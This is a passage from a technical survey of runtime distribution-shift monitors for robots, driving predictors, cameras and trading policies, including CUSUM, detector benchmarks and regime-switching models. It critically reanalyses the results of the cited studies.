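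Cooper and Meyn question whether every early alarm should be penalized in full. In their example, a car engine makes a noise, gradually loses power and seizes up an hour later. A driver warned shortly before the engine seizes will be glad of the warning, though by the usual definition it is a false alarm. They therefore set a penalty of κ for each reading by which an alarm is early and 1 for each reading by which it is late. By this measure, the recession call of November 1979 was a small error. The best threshold grows roughly with the logarithm of κ, and in their numerical examples this approximation is close when κ is about 25 or more.

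Sometimes meeting a deadline matters more than minimizing average loss. If the robot usually falls by its fourth step on ice, the alarm has to come within about three. With a divergence of 2 per reading, Lorden's formula gives an average delay of three readings only if γ is at most e⁶, or about 400 readings. At one reading per second, that means a needless stop about every seven minutes. No detector using the same slip readings can do much better. Adding an independent, equally informative signal would double the divergence to 4, and the same delay would then be possible with one false alarm every 160,000 readings, or almost two days.

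## Which signals from the agent should the monitor watch?

The monitor can raise an alarm sooner if each reading changes more when the surroundings change, so the choice of signal matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Foot slip is a simple example, but the delivery robot's engineers could also record the camera images, the gap between predicted and actual movement, the reward, the spread of the policy's action probabilities, or the route of a whole delivery round.

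### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Changes it reveals best | Changes it can miss | When the value arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Faulty sensors, rare states | New dynamics, while the states still look ordinary | At the same step |
| Prediction error | New dynamics | A new reward | One step later |
| Reward | A new reward, falling performance | Changes that have not yet affected the task | With the reward, perhaps only at the end |
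| The policy's uncertainty | Rare states | Familiar states that behave differently | Before the action |
| Summary of an episode | Small, lasting changes | Brief faults | After one or many episodes |

Observations need the least preparation. A monitor that compares them with the reference data can detect dirt on the camera immediately, but it cannot detect ice until the ice has put the robot in an unusual posture.

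To use prediction errors, the engineers first train a model of the dynamics, like those in RL-CD, on the reference data. This signal is most useful on the robot's first icy step, when only the result of the action is unusual. Disagreement among several such models is a related signal, available one step earlier because it compares predictions with one another instead of with the outcome. But on the first icy step, the models would all make the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement would not reveal the ice.

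Reward is the most direct evidence that the operator has begun to value something different, but it can carry little information. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) uses a maze in which the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each episode runs until the agent reaches the goal, so the total reward is always 1, however much the maze's dynamics have changed, and only the time at which the reward arrives is informative. A deployed robot may receive no reward at all, because designers often compute reward in simulation from quantities that a real robot cannot measure.

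The policy's uncertainty is available before the robot moves, but Prashant and colleagues found it a weak signal of changed dynamics. Some newer robot policies draw each action at random from several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such actions can vary greatly from one step to the next. Steadiness is therefore an unreliable sign of success, and a policy with constant outputs can still leave the robot stalled or drifting off course.

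None of these signals identifies the cause of a change. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of how to tell from the data alone which part of the interaction has changed.

### Eight detectors on one lander

Mittag and colleagues compared many of these signals in their July 2026 benchmark on a single task, landing a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test environment. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires one of three engines or none. The agent could already land reliably, and they did not retrain it. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then used them to score 20 flights with each of nine faults, always starting the fault at step 166.

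| Detector | What it scores | Average AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model | Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Window features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the reading in the reference data | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
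| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the reading from a compressed copy | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average reading, allowing for correlations | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar flights separate | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation of one statistic | 0.495 | 146 |

These AUROCs come from the matched-time comparison described earlier, in which Mittag and colleagues paired each faulty flight with a clean one that had the same random seed and compared their scores from step 166 onwards. Matching times mattered most for the Lyapunov detector, whose scores drifted even on clean flights, separating later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.901 when scores after a fault were compared with those before it, but 0.539 at matched times. The prediction model's average fell much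 less, from 0.935 to 0.874. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of drift in the errors of learned models.

CUSUM's average of 0.495 is no better than guessing. The proofs that no detector is faster apply to a version of CUSUM that keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios. The benchmark's version instead adds up how far a single statistic lies above its average on clean flights, minus a fixed allowance. If that statistic tends to rise late in every flight, the total rises whether or not there is a fault.

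The results for each fault show more than the averages do:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its average delay | Shortest average delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window features | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window features | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Some readings swap places in time | Window features | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| "Regime switch" | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
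| Readings come several steps late | Prediction model | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| An engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Every movement is too large | Prediction model | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | Prediction model | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | Prediction model | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |

A delay of 334 steps means that no alarm came before the end of the flight.

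At full strength, the "regime switch" moves the recorded observations by two standard deviations and triples their variance, while the lander flies as before. Suddenly miscalibrated sensors would have much the same effect. This is not the kind of switch that a hidden Markov model describes. The fault never switched back, and none of the eight detectors was a hidden Markov model. The AUROC of 0.997 therefore shows that a large jump in the readings is easy to detect, but is not evidence for or against regime-switching monitors.

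Swapped and late readings both consist of values that the lander really produced. Swapping makes the readings jump about, which any statistic of a short window can detect. Late readings still describe a smooth, genuine flight, and their only fault is that they no longer match the actions. Mittag and colleagues added this delay to recordings of finished flights, so the policy never acted on the late readings. In a real lander, the policy would act on them, and the resulting bad steering might make the fault easier to detect.

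The low score for the main-engine fault may be partly due to how the steps are labeled. Every step after 166 counts as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the dynamics are normal. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps after 166, a detector that caught every altered movement and scored the remaining steps like clean ones would reach an AUROC of only about 0.63. It could do better only if the altered flight path also revealed the fault while the engine was off.

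Kernel density did best when the engine was stuck because the wrong thrust soon carries the lander into unusual positions. The method detects the consequences of the fault but does not identify the engine as the cause.

Detection depends on the size of the change as well as its kind. The score of 0.927 for enlarged movements appears to come from a setting that multiplies each movement by 2.2. The same prediction model scored 0.608 when movements were only 15% too large. All these figures come from one environment and one trained policy, so the ranking of the detectors may well change with others.

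### Why the best-ranked detector was so late

On average, the prediction model took 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, longer than any other detector. It was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the largest error on held-out clean transitions. The model can still have a high AUROC, which only requires most errors during a fault to exceed a typical clean error.

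The threshold also applies to each error separately, so evidence does not build up. If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.927 corresponds to a shift of about two standard deviations, as large as the shift in slip from wet floor to ice. A well-designed CUSUM needs about five independent readings to detect a shift that large, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Prediction errors are neither normally distributed nor independent, so the real delay would be longer, but the alarm rule, not the signal, probably causes most of the 297-step delay.

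The shortest delays in the table should also be read with caution. Window features raised an alarm 73 steps after the readings began to arrive late, although their AUROC for this fault was 0.533, close to guessing. Most detectors use a high percentile of clean scores as their threshold. If the scores were independent and the threshold were the 99th percentile, one clean step in 100 would set off an alarm, so a detector that did not respond to the fault would still appear to find it after about 100 steps. Delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false alarm rate, and the benchmark does not equalise these rates.

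### Two simple statistics

Window features did almost as well as the prediction model, with no model of the dynamics. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduce such features to two. For each measured quantity, their detector takes the last ten readings and computes:

- their mean;
- the similarity of the newest reading x₁₀ to the nine before it, 1.5 × exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences (x₁₀ − xᵢ)² and σ is a tuning constant.

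If ten slip readings are all 2 cm, d is 0 and the similarity is 1.5. If the newest reading is 3 cm instead, d is 9, and with σ² = 9 the similarity drops to 0.55. The mean responds to lasting changes in level, and the similarity responds to changes in short-term behaviour. An isolation forest turns each pair of mean and similarity values into an anomaly score. This standard method scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. The detector then averages the scores over all measured quantities.

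Aljaafari and colleagues trained their detector on 45 episodes and tested it on 100, in three simulated tasks: CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Reacher and Pusher, where a robot arm reaches for a target or pushes an object. They compared it with a prediction model of the same type as in the LunarLander benchmark and with DEXTER, an earlier detector that computes 794 features per window. A selection of the AUROCs shows how much depends on the fault:

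| Task and fault | Two statistics | Prediction model | 794 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, medium noise in the observations | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Reacher, strong noise in the observations | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Reacher, medium noise in the dynamics | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Reacher, severe noise in the actions | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Pusher, minor rescaling of the actions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

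In the first three rows, each noise value depends on the one before. A detector can use that dependence if it looks at a window of ten readings, but not if it judges one transition at a time. On severe faults in Reacher's actions, the prediction model had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, far better than DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72, so the paper's summary that DEEDEE matches or surpasses its rivals is too broad.

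Its advantage in speed is clearer. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for the prediction model and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues also tested two change-point detectors from the statistics literature, one for shifts in the mean of normally distributed data and one for changes that affect only some of many data streams. Both scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on Reacher's noise tests, which also suggests that a sound detection rule cannot make up for a signal that hardly changes.

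All these AUROCs count the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it in the same episode as abnormal. The same comparison inflated the Lyapunov detector's score on LunarLander. Without fault-free runs to compare at the same time steps, it is hard to know how much of each AUROC is due to drift rather than the fault.

Prediction errors and simple statistics detect different faults, so an operator might want both. But combining scores doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues added two kinds of score for image classifiers, the sum helped some models on one set of unfamiliar pictures but had no clear advantage on two others. In a regime-switching model that reads several signals at once, any signal unaffected by the change adds variation to the surprise without adding evidence.

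### Whole episodes

Lee and Shim treat an episode as a sequence of states and measure how much it differs from a reference episode. The best-known measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the robot usually passes through rooms A, B, C and D but today goes through A, B, E, C and D, the distance is 1 because one room was inserted. Lee and Shim tried ten distance or similarity measures and tested differences between groups of episodes at the 5% significance level.

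Their maze is a five-by-five grid in which a move goes astray 20% of the time. To simulate a change, they added random noise to these probabilities at four strengths and generated 1,000 episodes at each. The four strengths and two kinds of policy gave eight cases with a change, and they added ten without one. Three of the ten measures classified all 18 cases correctly. The other seven each missed one to three changes, and none gave a false alarm.

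Ten cases without a false alarm are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. If each case had a 25% chance of a false alarm, a set of ten would have none about once in 18 tries.

The distances also do not grow steadily with the size of the change. With a fixed choice of action in each cell, the average Levenshtein distance from the best path was 2.65 without noise, then 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 as the noise increased. At the second noise level, the agent's paths were closer to the best path than they were without noise, so an alarm that responded only to rising distance would have missed that change.

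CartPole's state is continuous, so Lee and Shim sorted each of its four variables into ten bins, which turned every state into a single symbol. They raised gravity in seven steps and lengthened the pole in seven more. Two measures detected all 14 changes without a false alarm, while the plain Levenshtein distance detected eight. But Lee and Shim trained a new network for every setting. Two separately trained networks may balance the pole differently even under the same gravity, so part of the difference between episodes may come from the networks. A monitor watches a single fixed policy, and this experiment does not show how much that policy's episodes would change.

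A summary of whole episodes comes too late to stop a robot on ice. It is better suited to slow wear, such as wheels or joints that gradually lose their grip, where a comparison every few hundred rounds would be soon enough. However, large samples can make even tiny differences statistically significant. The change from 2.65 to 2.75 in the maze was highly significant, but it is only about 6% of a standard deviation and may not affect the task at all.

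### Novelty is not failure

A shift in the signal can be large and still harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined a model that classifies tumours in tissue images. Images from two other sites both differed greatly from the familiar ones, but the model became substantially worse at only one of the sites. Accuracy can even rise after a shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies a pretrained model for data in tables. In one test, a task about incomes in the 1994 census, the familiar records described men and the new ones described women. The model was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on the women. An alarm for novelty would have correctly detected the change in the data, but it would not have helped anyone worried about errors.

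Li and colleagues go further and argue that common detectors do not measure novelty. They criticise both confidence scores and methods that measure how far a network's internal features lie from those of the training data. A network learns only the features its task requires. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by feature distance. The AUROC was 0.537, because the network's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs. By the same reasoning, a policy that learned to walk on dry and wet floors may have no internal feature that distinguishes ice.

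Regime-switching models and other models of the readings' probability density have a different weakness. They rate any improbable reading as surprising, even one that is less likely still in an unfamiliar environment. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar readings centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Average slip on ice is likewise two standard deviations above average slip on wet floor. A monitor that scores each slip by its surprise under the exactly correct wet-floor density has an AUROC of 0.855, while one that uses the slip itself as the score reaches 0.92. Surprise does worse because it is also high for unusually small slips, which ice almost never produces.

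The ideal score is the ratio of the new density to the old one, as in CUSUM, but the reference data contain only the old one. A more accurate model of normal conditions still leaves the new density unknown. Detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily when Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit its familiar image features less well. Surprise is still a useful signal, since 0.855 is far better than guessing, but better modelling of the reference data can improve it only so much.

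Their last objection is to the aim itself, since users may prefer a model that copes with noisy pictures or images from another hospital to one that raises an alarm. The two aims can conflict. One popular remedy, training the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar pictures, reduced accuracy on mildly altered familiar ones by more than 10% in their test. A separate monitor avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the policy unchanged.

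### Performance arrives late

Measuring performance directly is the obvious way to detect failure, but the usual objection is that the measurements come too late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason operators commonly track the data instead, even though detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. In one hospital application, a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the correct answer can take two weeks to arrive.

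The clearest sign that the delivery robot is failing is a fall. With the 5% chance of falling at each icy step assumed earlier, a monitor that relied on falls would take 20 steps on average to get its first signal, and it could never prevent the first fall. CUSUM on the slip readings takes about five steps, during which the robot falls in about 23% of cases. Even prompt measurements of performance can be slow to reveal a decline. With 1,280 labelled cases, *When to Trust a PFN* counts a drop in accuracy as harmful only if it exceeds about 4.8 percentage points, because a smaller one could be chance.

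Several methods try to estimate the harm without waiting for the outcome. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement in three steps:

1. Train a classifier with a probability distribution over its outputs, from which the monitor can draw many slightly different sets of answers.
2. On batches of familiar data, record how often the most dissenting set differs from the classifier's own answers.
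3. In deployment, compute the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded figures.

The method is based on the idea that alternative answers differ most where the classifier is likely to be wrong. On tissue images from another hospital, which reduce the classifier's accuracy, it raised an alarm for 89% of batches of only 10 images, compared with 16% for a detector based on feature distance. On hospital records from later years, where accuracy hardly fell, it correctly raised few alarms. It was much less reliable on heart-disease data, where it detected 38% of harmful shifts with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and results varied widely between repeated runs.

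*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors in place of true ones, and calibrates the alarm threshold to control false alarms even when the estimates are imperfect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines a shift as harmful when performance drops too far, and limits the chance of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred.

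These methods monitor models that make predictions, but monitoring an agent is harder. When the agent first steps on ice, alternative policies trained on the same dry and wet floors would probably choose similar actions, so their disagreement would stay low. An estimate of harm can therefore fail in the same situations as the policy.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for robots that combines novelty with uncertainty. To measure novelty, it averages how unusual recent observations are over a short window, so one odd image has little effect. To measure uncertainty, it scores how widely the policy's possible actions spread, allowing for situations where several different actions are equally good. Engineers need only a few successful runs to train and calibrate the monitor. They can use such runs to estimate how often it raises false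 alarms, but not how many failures it would miss.

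## How well have regime-based monitors done in driving and trading tests?

A self-driving car must predict where nearby vehicles will go, and its prediction errors are a natural signal for a monitor. But these errors vary a lot even on familiar roads. They are small behind a steady line of cars on a highway and large at a junction full of cyclists and turning traffic, so a single threshold tends to give false alarms at the junction or miss real trouble on the highway. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, treat easy and difficult stretches as two regimes. They fitted hidden Markov models with different numbers of regimes to errors from ordinary driving, and the model with two regimes and normally distributed errors fitted best.

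### Comparing pairs of errors

Their monitor never computes a regime probability. The hidden Markov model describes familiar driving and supports the proofs, but the alarm depends only on how errors follow one another:

1. Pair each prediction error with the one before it, giving (eₜ₋₁, eₜ).
2. Collect the errors in blocks of 50, about five seconds of driving at ten readings per second. Each block contains 49 pairs.
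3. Measure the distance D between the block's pairs and the pairs in the reference data.
4. Update a running total: W = max(0, W + D − ζ), where the offset ζ is 0.05.
5. Raise an alarm when W passes a threshold b.

The last two steps are CUSUM with D − ζ in place of the log-likelihood ratio, so the monitor doesn't need a description of the new conditions.

The distance D is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It starts from a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two points from 0 to 1. Guo and Su use the Gaussian kernel

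k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.8.

If X and X′ are random pairs from the block, and Y and Y′ are random pairs from the reference data, then

D² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

With this kernel, D is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The monitor uses pairs of consecutive errors because looking at single errors would miss a change in their order. As an invented example, suppose that errors in the familiar environment are 1 or 3, equally often, and come in long runs of the same value. Nearly every reference pair is then (1, 1) or (3, 3). If the errors start to alternate strictly, the distribution of single errors doesn't change, so their discrepancy is zero. But the pairs are now (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the discrepancy for pairs is 0.96.

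Guo and Su take their guarantees from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case average delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold b, provided that the change alters the distribution of pairs enough. They also prove that the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially with b. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as it does for CUSUM, though perhaps with a larger constant. Zhang and colleagues compare each block with a fresh block from a parallel stream in which nothing has changed. A car has no such stream, so Guo and Su compare each block with a fixed distribution estimated in advance.

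### Results on recorded traffic

Guo and Su tested the monitor on recordings from NGSIM (American highways), nuScenes (mixed traffic in Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). The prediction errors came from two learned predictors, GRIP++ and FQA. To create unfamiliar conditions, they shifted the recorded positions of vehicles by half a metre on average and at most a metre, while keeping speed and acceleration within three standard deviations of the training average. The shifts raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89.

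The results below are for GRIP++. The best competing method was mode-aware CUSUM, developed earlier by the same researchers. The last column gives the share of normal readings that GRIP++ would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of abnormal ones.

| Recordings | AUROC, new monitor | AUROC, mode-aware CUSUM | AUROC, ordinary CUSUM | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 24% |
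| nuScenes | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 31% |
| ApolloScape | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 39% |

At comparable false alarm rates, the new monitor's delays were 15 to 35% shorter than those of the best competing sequential method. Its delay also rose less than that of ordinary CUSUM under two error distributions that produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The new monitor's delay rose from 17.5 steps to 20.5 and 20.7, or by 17 and 18%, although the paper's discussion gives 6 and 9%. The delay of ordinary CUSUM rose by 38 and 52%.

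The new monitor did less well in another comparison, where no method was given the distribution of errors after the change. It took 16.7 steps on average to detect the change, while a robust CUSUM, which assumes only that errors rise by at least a fixed amount, took 16.4. The robust method also needs only the reference data, so this test shows no gain in speed from the more elaborate comparison of pairs.

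### How long do the regimes last?

Guo and Su's fitted probabilities of switching regime are between 0.87 and 0.91 at roundabouts, at intersections without signals and in areas full of pedestrians. With a switching probability of 0.9, a regime lasts 1.1 steps on average, or about a ninth of a second, and no traffic situation changes that fast. These values suggest that the high-error regime does not typically persist for several steps, although Guo and Su write that it does.

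One version of the paper labels the same numbers as probabilities of *staying* in a regime. This would explain the results for crowded intersections, but highway traffic, with values of 0.15 and 0.32, would then change regime on most steps. The rapid switching may be due to how the errors were recorded. The target vehicle can be any neighbour, so if the target changed between readings, the error could jump even though the traffic had not changed.

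Long regimes would be a problem for the monitor because it compares each five-second block with the long-run mixture of both regimes. In the invented example, a block containing only errors of 1 has a discrepancy of 0.71 from the reference data, even though errors of 1 are familiar. A minute in a traffic jam could produce a dozen consecutive blocks from a single regime, and their discrepancies would accumulate in the running total. With a Hamilton filter for the same two regimes, the surprise would rise only briefly. Guo and Su's method is therefore suited to regimes that alternate many times within a block. Slower switching requires longer blocks under the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, and longer blocks delay the alarm.

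### Delays and false alarms that are hard to interpret

The algorithm checks its total only at the end of a block. If changes came at random points and the next check always raised the alarm, the delay would average about 25 steps, which is longer than the reported 17.5. A footnote on computing requirements mentions a sliding window, so the experiments may have used overlapping blocks, each starting one reading after the last. That would explain the short delays, but the theorems are about separate blocks. If the delays were instead counted in blocks, 17.5 would be almost a minute and a half of driving.

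The false alarm rate is even less clear. Guo and Su measured the 17.5-step delay at a "mean time to false alarm" of about 2, but gave no unit. The unit cannot be steps, because a detector that raised a false alarm every two steps or so would also raise an alarm within a few steps of a change. If the unit is blocks, the mean time is about 100 steps, or one false alarm every ten seconds. The 2 could also be a base-10 logarithm, which is how their earlier study reports this time, and that would also mean about 100 steps.

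A logarithmic scale does not fit the comparison with robust CUSUM, where the mean time to false alarm is about 1. On that scale, false alarms would be ten steps apart. The detection delays in the same comparison are longer, at 16 to 33 steps, even though alarms should come sooner after a change. Reading the values as thousands of steps would fit both comparisons and would mean one false alarm about every three minutes. That would still be far too many for a car that braked or handed control to its driver at every alarm.

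The offset also weakens the guarantee on false alarms. Guo and Su set it to the average discrepancy of familiar blocks, so the running total has no tendency to fall while conditions are normal. The mean time to a false alarm therefore grows roughly with the square of the threshold rather than exponentially. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires an offset larger than twice a noise term. For blocks of 50, that term is at least 0.20, so the offset must exceed 0.40. Even if the fixed reference halves this requirement, an offset of 0.05 is much too small.

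Because the driving monitor does not meet the condition, the evidence for its false alarm rate has to come from experiments, where the missing unit matters most. False alarms are not necessarily frequent when the condition is unmet. Zhang and colleagues did not meet it in their own experiments either, yet in a simulated power network their method detected a large shift in about six readings, with one false alarm in roughly 14,000.

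### Predictors that do not act

The artificial shifts make the monitor's task easier in one respect, because the unfamiliar movements are also the ones that cause the predictor to fail. Guo and Su based the shifts on a method for attacking trajectory predictors, which searches for small, physically plausible movements that cause large errors. The test does not show how the monitor would respond to a strange but harmless junction, or to snow, which Guo and Su give as an example of an unfamiliar condition.

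In the first study in this line of work, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) altered a single past position in a vehicle's track. In one case, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction errors with and without this change was 0.20. For one false alarm in 10,000 readings, Lorden's formula then gives a detection delay of about 45 readings if the errors are independent. The predictors forecast 6, 12 or 25 frames ahead, depending on the recordings. A prediction's full error is known only after that many frames, so a monitor in a moving car would have to wait that long in addition to the detection delay.

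The system under test was also a predictor, not a policy, and it ran on recorded traffic that its bad predictions could not affect. In a real car, a bad prediction could make the policy brake, and the reactions of the drivers behind would change the next errors. Neither study tests whether the monitor still works under these conditions, or whether an alarm would come in time to prevent a crash.

### Judging each error by its regime

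Guo and Su (2025) introduced mode-aware CUSUM in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*. The method assigns each error to the low-error or high-error regime, whichever is more probable given that error alone. It then scores the error against that regime's distribution and adds the score to that regime's running total. Each total has its own threshold, which depends on how much the regime's last 50 errors varied.

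They compared the method with an ordinary CUSUM in simulations with different kinds of switching. The first number in each cell is the delay in steps, and the second is the mean time to false alarm, converted from logarithms:

| How the regimes switched | Ordinary CUSUM | Mode-aware CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 12.3; 2,800 | 11.8; 3,000 |
| At random, without memory | 13.8; 1,800 | 12.9; 2,600 |
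| As a Markov chain | 18.7; 1,200 | 11.2; 2,200 |
| In an arbitrary pattern | 17.2; 1,300 | 12.0; 2,500 |

With Markov switching, the mode-aware version was 40% faster and gave about half as many false alarms. This is the clearest evidence in these driving studies that accounting for regimes can help a monitor. The gain is small when regimes rarely switch.

The main results assume that the monitor knows the distribution of errors after the change. In a separate test without this knowledge, the detection delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895. The monitor could also miss fog on an empty highway if the fog raised errors only to the level of a busy junction, as with polished stone in the robot example.

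Mode-aware CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.93 with GRIP++ in the earlier study, but only 0.77 to 0.88 in the later one. This is surprising because the artificial shifts raised errors by about 150% in the later study, compared with only about 30% in the earlier one. The two studies built their shifts differently and may have given the detector different information, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

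### Learning when to expect a change

*STREAM-OOD* (Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, June 2026) presents a monitor for street cameras that adjusts how often it expects changes. It gives every frame a novelty score and feeds the scores to Bayesian online change-point detection. At every step, a small neural network computes the hazard rate, the expected rate of changes, which Adams and MacKay kept constant. The network's inputs are the current score, its latest movement, its recent average and a signal from another part of the monitor.

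The test used 1,440 hours of video from 30 intersections in New York City. The recordings contain 679 periods of unusual conditions, from camera obstructions of about three minutes to construction work that lasted over 12 hours. Some obstructions and camera tilts were artificial, but the rain, snow and construction were real.

| Method | Delay in frames | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
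|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard rate of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Constant hazard rate, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard rate | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned rate was best on every measure. Saving half a frame is of little use for events that last at least three minutes, so the reduction in false alarms matters more. Even so, 1.6 false alarms an hour is about 38 per camera in a full day of normal operation.

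When Khalili and colleagues trained the network on 20 intersections and tested it on the other 10, the delay rose only to 3.2 frames and false alarms to 1.7 an hour, so the method works in new places. But the network learns from labelled examples of when conditions changed, which an engineer with only normal reference data does not have. The test also does not show how well the network would detect a *kind* of change missing from those examples.

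The learned rate also has a theoretical drawback. The results are no longer exact probabilities, because the rate depends on the current score and the algorithm then uses the same score again to update the run lengths. Like the other detectors, the street camera's monitor does not monitor a policy.

### Trained trading policies

Trading would allow a more direct test, because a trading policy does act. An operator could train a policy, freeze it, and let a hidden Markov model stop it when the market enters an unfamiliar regime. The available trading studies instead use regimes the model already knows to choose what to buy or how much risk to take.

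*Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Putri and Lesupi, 2026) describes the system closest to an off switch for share trading. Its model has three regimes, with low, moderate and high volatility, and a learned policy chooses among seven mixtures of American shares, government bonds and gold. The policy holds only shares when volatility is low or moderate, and only gold when it is high.

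The trading test used daily data from 2004 to 2025. The model and the policy were fitted to the first 70% and tested on the rest. Each trade took effect a day after the signal. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the annual return divided by its volatility, and the largest fall is measured from a previous peak.

| Strategy in the test period | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
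| Learned policy with regimes | 14.3% | 0.83 | 23.5% |
| Best asset for each regime, by a fixed rule | 12.6% | 0.79 | 21.8% |
| Equal shares of all three assets | 9.1% | 0.83 | 24.0% |
| Shares only | 13.2% | 0.65 | 35.7% |

The learned policy avoided much of the largest fall in shares and earned slightly more than holding them. But its Sharpe ratio was no better than that of splitting the money equally among the three assets, which needs no model. The test also ignored trading costs, even though the policy exchanges the whole portfolio each time the high-volatility regime begins or ends, and the fitted probabilities imply that this regime begins about twice a year. The test did not compare the policy with a learned policy that ignored regimes, so it is hard to say how much the hidden Markov model contributed.

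The training period ran to about 2019 and included the 2008 financial crisis, so the training data already contained a high-volatility regime. The test period included the pandemic crash of 2020, which the model could only assign to one of its existing regimes. Moving into gold happened to be a reasonable response to both crises.

Duong and Huynh (2026) ran a stricter test in *PPO-HRAP*, with a trading cost of 0.1% and separate periods for training (2010–2017), tuning (2018–2019) and testing (2020–2022). Their regimes come from fixed rules about recent price trends and the VIX, an index of expected share volatility, rather than from a hidden Markov model. The amount invested is a weighted average of the trained policy's choice (40%) and the rule's (60%). In the main run, this combination returned 27.6% over the three test years. Its largest fall was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for holding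 shares throughout.

Over five training runs, however, a policy with no regime rule, trained only for profit with another algorithm, had a better average Sharpe ratio. Its largest fall in value was also smaller, though its return was lower. The pandemic was new to the trained policy, but the designers had already written a "crisis" category and a response to it into the rules. Market turbulence in 2011 would also have met the rule's condition for high volatility, so the pandemic did not test whether the system could recognise something unforeseen.

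In *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026), a hidden Markov model classifies the market as "bull", "bear" or "crisis", and this regime determines the limits for a learned policy. This resembles a safety monitor, but all three regimes occur in the training data. *Recursive Multi-Agent Trading System* (2026) also uses a hidden Markov model with similar regimes, but its emergency stop does not use their probabilities. The stop halts trading when losses, volatility or a measure of geopolitical risk passes a fixed threshold.

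The timing of a switch also matters. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that a slow classifier can leave the wrong policy running, while a fast one can switch needlessly. In *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024), a model with more persistent regimes outperformed a hidden Markov model on share indices from three countries, though the study involved no learned policy.

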